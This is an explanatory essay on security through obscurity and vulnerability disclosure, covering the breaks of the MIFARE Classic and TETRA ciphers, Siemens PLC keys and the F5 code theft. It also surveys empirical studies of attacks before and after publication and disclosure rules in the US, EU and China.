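
In the 2000s, passengers in London and other cities paid fares with contactless cards built around the MIFARE Classic, a chip made by NXP, formerly Philips Semiconductors. Offices used the same chip in door passes. The card and the reader check by radio that they hold the same key, then encrypt what they exchange. NXP used its own cipher, CRYPTO1, for this and did not publish it.

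The Mifare cipher stayed secret for about 14 years, while NXP sold more than a billion chips. Nohl, Evans and colleagues explain in *Reverse-Engineering a Cryptographic RFID Tag* that vendors thought most attackers could not recover a cipher from silicon alone. The team photographed the layers of a chip through an ordinary microscope, used software to recognise the repeating parts of the circuit, and worked out the remaining details from messages between cards and readers. Karsten Nohl and two collaborators announced the result on 28 December 2007, according to the UVA Security Research Group's *Mifare Cipher Exposed* (2008).

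CRYPTO1 has 48-bit keys, and the roughly 281 trillion possible keys were already too few. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had shown that a moderately funded attacker could try every key of a 56-bit cipher, which has 256 times as many. CRYPTO1 had avoided such an attack mainly because outsiders did not know how it worked. Once they did, an array of 64 programmable chips could try every key in under 50 minutes. Nohl (2008), a set of slides for a security conference, priced such an array at $100,000. The cards' random numbers were also predictable, which made cheaper attacks possible. Cards with longer keys and established ciphers cost at least twice as much as the MIFARE Classic, so secrecy had in effect been a cheaper substitute for a better cipher.

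The announcement encouraged a team at Radboud University in Nijmegen to try a different method. Garcia, de Koning Gans and colleagues (2008), in *Dismantling MIFARE Classic*, recovered the cipher by studying the messages between cards and readers, using a device that cost about €40. They also made educated guesses from a description of a related NXP cipher that was already online. Their best attack recovered a key from a genuine reader in less than a second, and they successfully tested their attacks on London's Oyster card and the Dutch OV-chipkaart. Someone with the keys can copy a card or return it to an earlier state.

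NXP asked a Dutch court to stop publication of the Radboud article. It argued that publication would help people break into security systems and travel fraudulently, according to EDRi's *University researcher may publish their findings on NXP Mifare chip* (2008). An NXP director said the company had wanted to prevent large-scale cloning and to have time for extra security measures, according to DutchNews.nl's *Researchers can publish NXP chip exposé* (2008).

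On 18 July 2008, the judge in Arnhem refused NXP's request to block publication of an article about its chip. Radboud University Nijmegen (2008) announced that the ruling treated the article as protected by freedom of expression. That freedom could be limited only if there was an "urgent and obvious threat to society", as quoted in UVA Security Research Group's *NXP Lawsuit* (2008). Silicon Semiconductor reported that the court also held that NXP's damage came from making and selling a chip with shortcomings.

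This was a preliminary ruling, and its reasoning about blame deals with the maker's losses. Transit operators and building owners had not designed the chip but had to deal with the consequences, and NXP's request for time is more persuasive as a way to protect them. The article was due in October, more than nine months after Nohl's announcement. That was long enough to warn customers but probably not to replace the roughly 200 million cards in use, whose cipher was built into the hardware. The Dutch government had planned to use the chip in its national transit card but was already reconsidering that plan by January 2008.

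### The radio with a shortened key

TETRA is a radio standard for police forces, emergency services and armies. Utilities also use it, and a water company might send commands to remote pumping stations over it. The European standards body ETSI developed TETRA in the 1990s and published most of it, but gave the ciphers only to approved manufacturers, which had to sign non-disclosure agreements and build in protection against reverse engineering. Mobile phone networks had also relied on secret ciphers, two of which Marc Briceno reverse engineered from a phone in 1999, according to *Eavesdropping on GSM* (2011).

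TETRA's ciphers were kept secret for over two decades until Meijer, Bokslag and Wetzels (2023) recovered three of the four in *All cops are broadcasting*. They bought an ordinary Motorola radio, found firmware for similar models online, and used flaws in the radio's software and its protected chip to extract the ciphers. All three work for the Dutch consultancy Midnight Blue, and Wetzels also led the study of 45 industrial product families.

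ETSI approved the TEA1 cipher for general use, and many infrastructure operators rely on it. The cipher takes an 80-bit key but compresses the key to 32 bits before using it. One graphics card tried all the possible 32-bit keys in about 52 seconds. At the same speed, trying every 80-bit key would take about 460 million years. Anyone who knew the cipher could therefore decrypt intercepted traffic and encrypt forged messages.

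The shortening was deliberate. Brian Murgatroyd, who chairs the ETSI committee responsible for TETRA, said in Zero Day's *Interview with the ETSI Standards Organization That Created TETRA "Backdoor"* that export rules required it. An ETSI spokeswoman said that manufacturers knew about it and could have advised their customers. Murgatroyd agreed that customers would have difficulty judging the security of a private algorithm. He said that nobody knew of any attacks on TETRA, but accepted that an intelligence agency would not announce one.

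At least one other group had the secret ciphers before Midnight Blue published them. Researchers at Ruhr University Bochum had obtained TEA1 and TEA2 from an anonymous source and noticed the weakness in TEA1, but they did not intend to publish. If academics could get the ciphers this way, an intelligence service probably could too.

Not all of the secret ciphers proved weak. Meijer and colleagues found no serious weakness in TEA2, the cipher for European police and emergency services, so it still offers protection now that its design is public. They were suspicious of an odd feature in TEA3, its counterpart outside Europe, but a Bochum cryptographer told Zero Day that his team saw no way to exploit it.

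The most general flaw that Meijer and colleagues found affected all the ciphers and did not depend on knowing any of them. Radios set their clocks by broadcasts that anyone can fake, and an attacker who turns a radio's clock back can make it encrypt two messages in the same way, which helps to decrypt both. The flaw was visible in the published part of the standard, yet nobody had reported it. Meijer and colleagues suspect that the secrecy of the rest discouraged researchers. They also note that the equipment was hard to get, and publishing a specification evidently does little if few people can test it.

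Murgatroyd would have liked reviewers to examine the ciphers and publish their findings while the designs stayed secret. Such a review could have shown TEA1's users how secure the cipher was without revealing its design to attackers. But ETSI had not arranged one in 25 years, and outsiders could not review the ciphers without first uncovering the secret designs.

### Replacing one secret with another

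By the time of the interview, ETSI had created three new ciphers and kept them secret too, on the strong recommendation of governments. Murgatroyd said he did not know why ETSI did not publish them, and called obscurity "also a way of maintaining security". A few months later, his committee agreed by full consensus to publish all seven ciphers, old and new. ETSI (2023) explained in November that scrutiny of public ciphers lets people find and fix flaws before widespread deployment. That is a good reason to publish the new ciphers, but radios using the old ones had already been in service for many years.

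Midnight Blue had given manufacturers and other affected organisations more than a year's notice, and some radios received firmware updates for the clock problem. But a network stays vulnerable until somebody updates or replaces every old radio. No update can repair TEA1 without making it incompatible with existing equipment. An operator that changes ciphers has to convert every device, with no secure transition period, and many infrastructure operators are not allowed to use TEA2.

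Meijer and colleagues therefore suggested an extra layer of encryption between the sending and receiving radios. They could not vouch for the available products, whose designs were also secret. According to a session description from WHY2025 (2025), a hacker camp, the team later extracted one of these designs from a popular Sepura radio to find out whether the extra encryption was secure.

One variant reduces a 128-bit key to 56 bits, according to The Hacker News' *Radio Encryption Flaws* (2025). The researchers also showed that an attacker could play false voice messages to users of the extra layer, and that ETSI's earlier fix for the clock problem did not work. On networks that support several ciphers, an attacker who recovers the TEA1 key can use it against TEA2 or TEA3 traffic, because the ciphers share the key.

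As of August 2025 there were no patches for these flaws in TETRA, although a fix for the clock problem was on its way. There was no evidence that attackers had used the flaws. Midnight Blue advised users to switch to a stronger variant, turn off TEA1, and put standard internet encryption around their data. ETSI replied that the extra encryption layer recommended in 2023 was not part of its standard and that buyers could choose another. But buyers who had followed the 2023 advice had no easy way to tell which variant was weak.

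### One key for a family of controllers

Siemens added encryption to its S7-1200 and S7-1500 PLCs almost ten years before Claroty's *The Race to Native Code Execution in PLCs* (2022) described how to defeat it. Claroty, which sells security products for industrial networks, explains that when Siemens added the encryption, nobody had a practical way to give industrial devices individual keys and replace them, largely because of the work this would have created for plants. Siemens instead built the same private key into every controller of a product line.

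Claroty's researchers found that the firmware files did not contain the key, so they used a fault they had found earlier to run their own code on a controller and read the key from it. An intruder who has the key, knows the encryption method and can reach a controller or its traffic could recover the controller's password or impersonate it to the engineering workstation. CISA's *Siemens SIMATIC S7-1200 and S7-1500 CPU Families* warned that an attacker could get the key for a whole family by working offline on a single controller. The attacker could buy that controller and extract the key before going near a plant.

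The Siemens key came inside every unit, so it was part of the design, like a factory password, and plants could not change it. Claroty reported the problem to Siemens privately and left some details out of its public account. Siemens introduced a separate password for each controller and encrypted connections with managed keys, but a plant has to update both its controllers and its engineering software to benefit.

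### Source code in the wrong hands

Attackers can also steal a design from its owner. Large organisations use BIG-IP, a product line from the American company F5, to control access to their applications and keep them available. On 9 August 2025 F5 detected intruders who had long-term access to its systems, according to a regulatory filing reported in SiliconANGLE's *F5 says nation-state actor breached internal systems, stole BIG-IP development files* (2025). They had taken portions of BIG-IP's source code and information about vulnerabilities that F5 had not yet disclosed. *F5 Security Incident*, by the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, mentions that the breach has been attributed to a China-based espionage group and adds that independent reviews found no evidence of tampering with the code.

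F5 announced the theft on 15 October, 67 days after detecting it. BeyondMachines' *F5 Networks reports major nation-state breach* (2025) reported that F5 released patches the same day for 44 vulnerabilities, including those the intruders had read about. Daily Security Review's *F5 Admits Hackers Stole BIG-IP Source Code and Undisclosed Vulnerabilities* (2025) reported that CISA ordered US civilian agencies to find their BIG-IP devices, check whether the management pages were open to the internet, and install the updates by 22 October. Unit 42's *Threat Brief* (2025) reported more than 600,000 internet-facing hosts behind BIG-IP.

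The patches fixed the known faults, but Britain's National Cyber Security Centre worried that the thieves could search the code for more, according to Help Net Security's *F5 data breach* (2025). By Anderson's calculation, the defender is worst off when a closed system's code leaks after testing. F5 is probably in a better position than that because its own staff had the code. But it cannot make the code secret again, just as a project that closes its published code cannot recall the copies.

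The theft also shows a weakness in coordinated disclosure. While a vendor prepares patches, anyone who breaks in can steal and use its list of unfixed faults. Telling customers in August would have let them restrict access to their devices, but it would also have alerted other attackers that the faults existed.

### The delay that secrecy buys

Nohl concedes in his slides that obscurity adds security in the short run, but says the lack of outside review hurts later. The short run can last years. CRYPTO1 stayed secret for 14 years and the Siemens key for almost ten, about as long as a plant keeps a typical device. But that period starts when the design goes on sale, so customers who buy later get less protection. A utility that bought a Siemens PLC in the ninth year got about one year of protection from the hidden key. The Netherlands was preparing to build a national ticketing system on CRYPTO1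 when the secret was already 14 years old.

These periods also end at the first public announcement. The Bochum researchers show that somebody may know the secret before then, so the figures are upper limits on how long a design stayed secret.

When a secret design becomes known, every device that relies on its secrecy is exposed. Claroty obtained a key to a whole product line by studying one PLC, and one radio from a shop was enough to show that every TEA1 network was weak. The fix required customers to replace cards, convert radio networks or update controllers, while attackers needed only to read the published description or make the same discovery themselves. The damage depends on what else protects the device. TEA2 users lost little when Midnight Blue published their cipher, because it still has an 80-bit key that each network can change. A maker that wants to keep a design secret can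 limit the damage by giving each device or site its own key.

This evidence comes only from designs whose secrets came out. Researchers prefer widely used products that they already suspect, and they rarely publish failed attempts. Nobody can count the designs that are still secret or say how well they work. Some may have protected their users for decades, particularly in equipment that sold too few units to attract attention. Others may be known to a few outsiders who have reason to keep quiet, as TEA1 was before 2023.

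## What do the statistics say about publication and attack?

The secret ciphers and keys that researchers exposed are a handful of cases, each chosen because it looked worth attacking. Counts of attacks on hundreds of vulnerabilities give broader evidence, but nearly all these counts cover office and server software, which has far more users than industrial controllers and far more people recording attacks on it.

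### Attacks before and after publication

A honeypot is a computer placed on the internet as bait. It has no legitimate users, so its owner can treat any attempt to get in as an attack. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, analysed traffic from 14 honeypots during nine periods of five to seven days between November 2002 and December 2003. They picked 328 vulnerabilities at random from a public catalogue, searched the traffic for patterns that indicate an attempt to use each one, and found attempts on 44.

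The catalogue ran to 2004, so some of the vulnerabilities were still unpublished when the honeypots recorded attacks on them. Each case in this table is one vulnerability during one recording period.

| Status of the vulnerability | Cases | Cases with attacks | Average attacks per computer per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret | 214 | 37 (17%) | 0.55 |
| Published, no patch | 713 | 59 (8%) | 0.45 |
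| Published and patched | 2,025 | 57 (3%) | 0.07 |

The rows contain different vulnerabilities at different ages, so the apparent danger of secrecy and the apparent benefit of patches may not be real. The patched vulnerabilities that nobody attacked had been public for almost three years on average, long enough for attackers to lose interest. Some of the secret ones may have become public because somebody noticed the attacks.

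Arora and colleagues therefore looked at how attacks changed from one period to the next. They estimated that publishing a vulnerability added 0.74 attacks per computer per day, and that releasing a patch for a published one removed 0.48. The 0.74 figure is fragile because it averages eight comparisons, and the first three account for all of it. The other five average about zero. In the first comparison, most of the supposed effect came from a fall in attacks on secret vulnerabilities rather than a rise in attacks on published ones.

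With a second method, which controlled for lasting differences between vulnerabilities, the estimated effect of publication was only 0.11 extra attacks, and the estimated effect of a patch became an increase of 0.17 attacks rather than a decrease. A third method, which also controlled for the passing of time, showed attacks jumping on publication and then fading. It predicted tens of attacks a day, but the honeypots had recorded fewer than one on average, so only the shape of the curve is of much use.

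The timing of the first attack is easier to interpret. Attacks began an average of 40 days after publication when there was no patch, and 16 days after when a patch came out with the announcement. Attackers can find what the vendor changed by comparing the old code with the new, so they may learn more from a patch than from the announcement. These averages also come from a small number of vulnerabilities, and the honeypots recorded attempts, not damage.

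Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitras, of the security company Symantec, had download records from 11 million real computers running its products. In *Before We Knew It* (2012), they searched those records for malicious files known to exploit catalogued vulnerabilities. If a file had appeared on a computer before the vulnerability became public, attackers had been using a zero-day.

"Before We Knew It," a 2012 study of data from 11 million computers, found 18 vulnerabilities from 2008 to 2011 that attackers had exploited before public disclosure. Eleven of them had not previously been known as zero-days. Attackers had used the vulnerabilities secretly for 312 days on average. The longest case, at 30 months, was a Windows vulnerability that became famous through Stuxnet, though another malicious program had already been using it for more than two years. For 15 of the 18, attacks reached fewer than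 1,000 of the computers before disclosure.

Bilge and Dumitras found that attacks increased by between 2 and 100,000 times after vulnerabilities were disclosed. The figure needs caution because they counted downloads of the malicious files before disclosure, but detections by antivirus software afterwards. The software could recognise the files only once somebody knew what to look for. They also studied only vulnerabilities that attackers were known to use, which leaves out any that attackers ignored after publication.

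Even so, a change in counting is unlikely to explain a several-thousand-fold rise, and the number of different malicious files also grew steeply. But the figure doesn't show whether the public lost more after disclosure than before. A secret attack on a few chosen organisations can do great harm, while many of the later attempts may have hit computers that were already patched.

### Which vulnerabilities attackers use, and how soon

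Companies that buy vulnerabilities from researchers, such as the Zero Day Initiative, tell the vendor and protect their own subscribers before publishing. Economists had worried that attackers could discover a vulnerability by studying the new signatures in the subscribers' protective software. Ransbotham, Mitra and Ramsey (2008), in *Are Markets for Vulnerabilities Effective?*, tested this on 2.4 billion alerts from 2006 and 2007, collected by Ramsey's employer, SecureWorks, which monitored the networks of several thousand companies.

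Attackers used 153 of the 1,252 vulnerabilities that the researchers could match to signatures. Over the two years, there was no clear difference between vulnerabilities that a market had handled and the rest. But at any given moment in the first week after disclosure, a market vulnerability was about a quarter as likely to come under its first attack as one from elsewhere, and in the first month it was a little under half as likely. Both of these early results are statistically weak, since chance alone could produce differences that large almost one time in ten. The volume of alerts was about 28 per cent lower for market vulnerabilities, and that result is firmer.

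Markets handled only 345 of the 13,249 vulnerabilities in the US national catalogue for those years, and those 345 were not typical. Ransbotham and colleagues corrected for recorded differences such as complexity, but could not fully correct for how each vulnerability was discovered. Outside the markets, people often discover a vulnerability because attackers are already using it, which makes the other channels look worse.

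Vulnerabilities that had a signature on the day of disclosure were more than five times as likely to be attacked in the first week. Attackers may learn from signatures, but security companies also write signatures first for the vulnerabilities they expect attackers to use. Vulnerabilities that had a patch at disclosure had about half the risk of attack over the two years. This seems to conflict with the honeypot study, in which patches seemed to speed attackers up. Both findings can be true if a patch helps attackers write an exploit but leaves them fewer victims worth attacking.

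Three counts give a similar share of vulnerabilities that attackers used:

| Count | Vulnerabilities included | Attacked | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arora and colleagues | Random selection from a public catalogue | 44 of 328 | 13% |
| Ransbotham and colleagues | Those with a matching signature | 153 of 1,252 | 12% |
| Dragos, 2021 | Industrial ones with a free public exploit | 54 of just over 400 | About 13% |

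The agreement is probably a coincidence. Vulnerabilities with a signature or an exploit are more likely than most to interest attackers, which raises the share, while short observation periods and missed attacks lower it.

Attackers who do use a vulnerability often start quickly. Of the 153 attacked vulnerabilities in the SecureWorks data, 39 came under attack within a week and 74, almost half, within a month. Excluding zero-days, Bilge and Dumitras found exploits for 42 per cent of the vulnerabilities in their data within 30 days of disclosure. SecureWorld's median of 24 days for industrial equipment measures the time until somebody published an exploit, not the time until an attack. The two older figures predate the use of AI to write exploits, so they are a poor guide to how much warning a plant gets now.

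The amount of detail in the announcement seems to matter as well. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (2015), by Ransbotham and Mitra, compared vulnerabilities announced to everyone at once with those announced through limited channels first. Full disclosure made the first attack more likely on any given day, and attacks spread faster and reached more of the target systems.

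But the total volume of attacks did not change, according to a seminar summary from Temple University. The attacks just started earlier and ended sooner. *Should people who discover a software vulnerability make the information public?* (Ransbotham and Mitra, 2016) gives a similar account for general readers. Presumably attackers give up sooner because defenders react sooner. Organisations that patch promptly might even prefer this, but slow ones face the early attacks with their defences unchanged.

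### Open code against closed code

In 2010 Ransbotham used SecureWorks data to compare open-source and closed software, classifying the products by hand. Exploitation attempts on open-source software began about three days sooner and reached roughly 50 per cent more of the 960 customers in the study, according to LinuxInsider's *FOSS*. Anderson's critics would expect this result if access to the code helped attackers more than defenders.

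Dave Aitel, who had argued with Swire about obscurity six years earlier, thought the conclusion was wrong. In *Open Source Not Exploited More Often*, Aitel (2010) pointed out that one widely attacked flaw in WordPress, the open-source program behind many websites, could skew the comparison. He also objected that Microsoft releases patches in bundles, while open-source projects release each one when it is ready.

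The objection about bundles is a good one. If Microsoft fixes ten vulnerabilities in one update and attackers write an exploit for only the easiest, one in ten counts as exploited, although every computer without the update is open to attack. If an open project fixes the same ten over several months, attackers have a reason to write several exploits, because each fix blocks the previous exploit. More of the open project's vulnerabilities then count as exploited, even though its software is no easier to break into.

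Another bias may run the other way. Jay Lyman, an analyst quoted by LinuxInsider, asked how many vulnerabilities in proprietary code people had found but not reported. If closed vendors quietly fix routine faults and announce only those under attack, the announced ones will look unusually dangerous. The quiet fix to the WAGO controllers' software shows that vendors do make such fixes, but nobody knows how often.

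Schryen's *Is open source security a myth* compared published vulnerabilities and patches for 17 widely used open and closed packages. He found no significant difference between the two groups in how vulnerabilities came to light or how vendors patched them. With 17 packages, the study was likely to detect only a large difference. Packages also differ in many ways besides openness. For example, a browser with hundreds of millions of users attracts more people looking for vulnerabilities than an obscure mail program, whether or not its code is public.

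*Familiarity Breeds Contempt* (2010), by a group that included Jonathan Smith of the University of Pennsylvania, examined how long people take to disclose the first four vulnerabilities after a software release. It used up to ten years of data on popular operating systems, server programs and user applications, both open and closed source. Factors outside the software, including how well people know the system, influenced the pace of discovery much more than the software itself did.

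Vulnerability counts are a poor measure of which code is safer, because a low count can mean careful programmers, few users, a vendor that keeps quiet about faults or a product nobody has examined yet. VxWorks had a good record for some thirteen years while it contained the faults that Armis later announced. Comparing an open and a closed version of the same program, as Anderson suggested, would settle more, but none of these studies made that comparison.

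### Would attackers have found it anyway?

Publishing and fixing a vulnerability helps only if attackers might otherwise have used it. Rescorla doubted that fixing vulnerabilities does much to reduce the number that remain. But Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter studied OpenBSD, an open-source operating system, and found that people reported vulnerabilities in its older code less often as the years passed. This suggests that the number does fall.

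Bilge and Dumitras note that Rescorla had the more limited data. But a fall in vulnerability reports can also mean that fewer people are looking at old code, and OpenBSD's developers care about security much more than most developers do, so their success is weak evidence about a pump controller's firmware.

The supply of vulnerabilities matters because it determines how often two people searching separately find the same one. If attackers would have found a fraction *p* of the vulnerabilities that defenders fix, fixing 100 denies attackers 100*p*, or 5 if *p* is 5 per cent. The other 95 posed no danger until attackers learned of them from the announcement.

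This allows a rough estimate of whether publication leaves a plant worse off. Suppose attackers use 12 of every 100 published vulnerabilities, as in the SecureWorks data, and would use every one they found for themselves. Without publication, they would find a share *p*, so the plant would face 100*p* vulnerabilities. With publication, it faces 12, minus those it has protected itself against. If *p* is 10 per cent, the plant must protect itself against at least 2 of the 12 to be no worse off than without publication.

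| Share attackers would find anyway (*p*) | Vulnerabilities in use without publication | In use after publication | Share the plant must protect against to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2 | 12 | 83% |
| 5% | 5 | 12 | 58% |
| 10% | 10 | 12 | 17% |

The result depends heavily on *p*, and none of these studies measured it directly. In the honeypot data, attackers were using secret vulnerabilities in 17 per cent of cases. That is higher than the share they used after publication, so it is probably inflated by vulnerabilities that became known because of the attacks. Bilge and Dumitras found only 18 zero-days in four years, and missed 24 that Symantec's analysts knew about. Even the combined 42 is a tiny share of a catalogue that grew by more than 6,000 vulnerabilities a year in 2006 and 2007. But their method covered only Windows software and could not detect attacks aimed at a few organisations.

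A third hint comes from an earlier study that Bilge and Dumitras summarise, in which 15 per cent of vulnerabilities with known exploits had one by the day of disclosure. Many of those exploits were demonstrations by researchers, so the share that attackers had found must be lower. Together, the evidence leaves *p* somewhere between a fraction of 1 per cent and perhaps 15 per cent, a range that covers every row of the table.

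The table also counts all attacks equally. A zero-day held by a government may be more dangerous to a plant than a dozen published faults that amateurs try against any address they can find. For operators who mainly fear amateurs, the surge of attempts after publication is a bigger worry than zero-days.

For equipment that is insecure by design, *p* is close to 100 per cent, whatever the figure is for programming errors.

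### Which results apply to plants that patch slowly

The Symantec data come from Windows computers, so they apply best to a plant's Windows machines, including engineering workstations and many operator screens. None of these studies includes data on attacks against PLCs. A honeypot running Linux in 2003 can't show how many people would try to send commands to a Siemens controller.

The early surge after an announcement probably also happens with control equipment, at least equipment that anyone can reach from the internet. A plant whose next maintenance period is six months away will still be unpatched when the surge comes, and the patch may help attackers prepare. A few weeks' advance notice seems to help office networks, but it is too short for a utility that needs a year to install a fix. The utility can still use that time to disconnect a device, which counts as protection in the table.

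The finding that attacks end sooner after full disclosure is the one that applies least to control systems. If attackers lose interest because most targets have patched, they have no such reason to lose interest in old controllers. Attackers were targeting the Siemens S7 line in August 2026, after fifteen years of warnings about it.

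## What do the rules require to be published, reported or kept secret?

Few rules make information fully public or fully secret. Under most of them, a manufacturer, a government agency or a group of customers learns of a weakness before everybody else. A utility that needs months to act on a warning would like to hear it before attackers do. How much a plant benefits depends on who is told before it and what they do with the information.

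### Customers and the public

Under coordinated disclosure in the United States, a researcher reports a vulnerability to the manufacturer, often through CISA, and CISA publishes an advisory once there is a fix or a precaution to recommend. If the manufacturer does not respond, CISA's policy allows it to publish 45 days after its first attempt to contact the manufacturer, even if there is no patch. The manufacturer gets time to prepare, but most plant owners learn of the vulnerability from the advisory, on the same day as attackers.

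Some manufacturers tell only their customers about security flaws. Emerson's Ovation is a distributed control system, which coordinates many controllers across a large plant. Chemical Facility Security News repeated an estimate from Twitter that Ovation had about 51 per cent of the power generation market, but found no advisories for it on ICS-CERT's site. Emerson apparently warned the owners privately.

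That can work well when the manufacturer knows every owner, as it may with a system this large. Owners get a head start, and the manufacturer avoids admitting a mistake to potential buyers. It works badly for a PLC that a contractor bought from a distributor, or for software like ProConOS that other companies build into their own controllers. An attacker who buys the product may also receive the warnings.

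Chemical Facility Security News prefers public notices even where the manufacturer can reach every owner. Plants without security staff rely on the manufacturer's description of the risk, and outsiders can correct it only if they see it. A plant's senior managers, investors and regulators also need to know about a warning before they can ask whether the engineers dealt with it. These are good reasons to publish eventually, but they don't require telling the public at the same time as the owners.

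A common compromise is to warn customers privately, wait, and then publish. According to the blog, the customers manufacturers can contact are generally the larger ones. A small water utility may therefore hear last, although it probably needs the extra time more than larger customers do.

### Keeping the details of the grid secret

American energy regulators protect information about particular sites more strictly than information about products. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which regulates interstate electricity and gas, restricts "critical energy infrastructure information". This category covers engineering details, vulnerabilities and detailed designs that could help somebody plan an attack, but not a site's general location. In 2015 Congress exempted this information from the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records. People with a legitimate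 need can still apply for access if they sign a non-disclosure agreement.

Under CIP-011, a binding standard from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), utilities must identify information that could help somebody get into the control systems of the high-voltage grid, and protect it while they store, send, use and dispose of it. A network diagram or a collection of network addresses normally counts, but a device name on its own does not. The standard does not stop a manufacturer from publishing a protocol, and it does not apply to a town's sewage pumping station.

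This division fits the evidence from RAND and from the attacks on plants, since attackers who want a particular physical effect need details found only at the site. But it also limits public scrutiny. Residents who oppose a new power line may get the engineering studies, but cannot discuss the restricted parts openly. In 2018 NERC announced a $2.7 million penalty against a utility whose contractor had left records of the utility's equipment exposed online, but did not name the utility. Unlike secrecy about the equipment, which protected the grid, withholding the name mostly protected the utility from scrutiny by its own customers.

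### The dispute over outage reports

In June 2004 the US Department of Homeland Security urged the Federal Communications Commission to keep telephone companies' reports of large service disruptions secret because it feared the reports would give terrorists a "virtual road map" to critical infrastructure. The commission wanted to extend the reporting duty to wireless networks and high-speed data lines.

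Schneier (2004), in *The Non-Security of Secrecy*, replied that attackers already look for the heavily connected hubs in a network, so the companies should protect the hubs rather than try to hide them. He thought that publishing outages forced companies to improve their service and let customers compare them. He also noted that the telephone companies had loudly supported the department, which he attributed to self-interest.

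Schneier's argument is strongest on incentives, but he treats keeping the reports secret almost as if the companies would stop making them. Under the department's proposal, the regulator would still have received the reports and could have put pressure on a company with a poor record. Customers would have lost the ability to compare companies, but they could have done so using the number, length and cause of outages, without knowing which building had failed. Schneier also concedes that secrecy keeps information from less capable terrorists, the people Carhart expects obscurity to discourage.

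In August 2004 the commission extended the reporting duty and made the reports confidential by default. The government received more information and the companies avoided embarrassment, but the public could no longer read such reports.

### The Aurora documents

In a 2007 test called Aurora, researchers at Idaho National Laboratory wrecked a large diesel generator by remotely misusing the equipment that connected it to the grid. CNN broadcast a video of the test that year, but the government shared the technical details only with utilities and others it thought needed them. NERC sent warnings to the industry in 2007 and 2010.

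In 2014 someone asked the Department of Homeland Security, under the Freedom of Information Act, for records on Operation Aurora, a hacking campaign against Google and other companies. In July the department instead released about 840 pages on the unrelated Aurora generator test. Some pages reportedly named particular installations, and critics complained that the department had given attackers a list of targets.

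The documents explained how the damage happens and named installations, and these two kinds of information deserved different treatment. The explanation could help engineers, equipment buyers and state regulators who had not received the private warnings. An expert attacker would have learned less from it, because power engineers had long known that connecting a generator at the wrong moment can damage it. The names of installations helped hardly any defenders, because the owners already knew which sites they ran.

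The department could have released the explanation and removed the names. It appears to have confused two projects that shared a name, so the episode is weak evidence of how well officials weigh disclosure when they do so deliberately. Investigators are not known to have linked any attack to the documents.

### Reporting attacks in Europe

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act covers most hardware and software that connects to other devices, including industrial controllers. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities in their products that attackers are using. They report through a platform run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency (Markovic, 2026, *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*). The European Commission's guide, *Cyber Resilience Act*, gives the official deadlines, and the table adds what users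 and the public receive.

| Information | When | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Within 24 hours of the manufacturer becoming aware | One national incident response team and, normally, ENISA |
| Fuller notification | Within 72 hours | The same |
| Final report | Within 14 days of a remedy becoming available | The same |
| Warning and precautions | Promptly, with no fixed number of hours | Affected users, or all users where appropriate |
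| Entry in the European Vulnerability Database | After a remedy exists, if the manufacturer agrees | Everyone |

The national team normally passes the report on to its counterparts in every EU country where the product is on sale.

Manufacturers do not have to report a vulnerability that nobody has used in an attack, as Mondaq's *CRA Reporting Obligations* explains. But the duty to report covers old products, including the unsupported PLCs that many plants still use. Manufacturers that break the rules risk fines of up to €15 million or 2.5 per cent of their worldwide revenue.

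If an intruder stops a pump with an ordinary Modbus command, the manufacturer of a PLC that is insecure by design could claim that the PLC worked as intended and had no vulnerability to report. That claim is harder to defend because the Act's preamble gives weak identification and authentication as an example of a vulnerability.

Plant owners gain most from manufacturers' duty to warn users, because the warning must include any necessary precautions. If the manufacturer is slow, the national team may warn users itself. According to Mondaq, the Commission lets manufacturers leave out technical details that would help attackers. A utility doesn't need those details to disconnect a PLC, as long as the warning names the model and the precaution.

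More duties begin on 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will have to publish information about vulnerabilities they have fixed, although in justified cases they may wait until users have had "the possibility to apply the relevant patch". A pumping station may formally have that possibility months before it can stop its pumps to install the patch. Manufacturers must also list their products' main software components, but need not give the list to customers. A utility could therefore still be unaware that one of its controllers contains ProConOS, though regulators could ask for the list. New products will also need secure default settings and protection against unauthorised commands, which should eventually help plants more than any notice about old products.

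It is too early to tell whether the reporting works. ENISA's page for the service, *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)*, lists an upgrade on 4 November 2026 but gives no count of reports, and the agency's first report on trends is not due until September 2028. Faster warnings will do little for organisations that respond slowly. Help Net Security's *EU cyber scores look healthy* (2026) reports that 45 per cent of IT service providers in a separate ENISA survey took more than three months to install critical patches on critical systems.

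### Reporting vulnerabilities to the Chinese state

China requires much more under rules that three government bodies issued in July 2021 and that took effect that September. Companies must give the authorities details of a vulnerability within two days of learning about it, even if no attacker has used it. Researchers may not publish details before the vendor has had a reasonable chance to release a fix, according to The Record's *Chinese government lays out new vulnerability disclosure rules*. The rules also forbid sharing unpublished details with foreign organisations other than the product's maker, so a Chinese researcher could not coordinate disclosure through CISA.

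The law firm Linklaters says that Chinese subsidiaries of American companies fall under the rules and can be fined for failing to report. A fault that one of them reports in Shanghai may also exist unpatched in a waterworks in Ohio.

In late 2021, a researcher at Alibaba's cloud business found a severe fault in Log4j, a widely used piece of open-source software. The company told the software's maintainers first. China's industry ministry thought Alibaba had been too slow to report the fault to the government, and suspended a partnership with the company for six months.

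Cary and Del Rosso (2023) traced in *Sleight of hand* how reports pass from the ministry to organisations with ties to China's intelligence services. The Record, introducing an interview with Cary, made the stronger claim that state-sponsored hackers receive the reports and exploit them. Microsoft suggested in 2022 that Chinese groups' growing use of zero-days probably reflected the rules' first full year in force.

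The evidence that security agencies can get the reports is stronger than the evidence of what they do with them. Microsoft's argument depends largely on timing, and Chinese groups may have used more zero-days for other reasons. But intelligence services seem to have influenced China's vulnerability reporting before 2021. In *China's Ministry of State Security Likely Influences National Network Vulnerability Publications*, Moriuchi and Ladd (2017) found that China's public database generally published vulnerabilities sooner than its American counterpart, and saw signs of the ministry's influence in the cases where it was slower.

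The US government also keeps secret some vulnerabilities that its own agencies find, and officials decide case by case whether to tell the vendor. China's rules instead require companies to report the faults they find to the state, and encourage researchers to do the same. This clearly benefits the state, but plant owners, in China or abroad, benefit only if someone uses a report to warn them.

### A collection worth stealing

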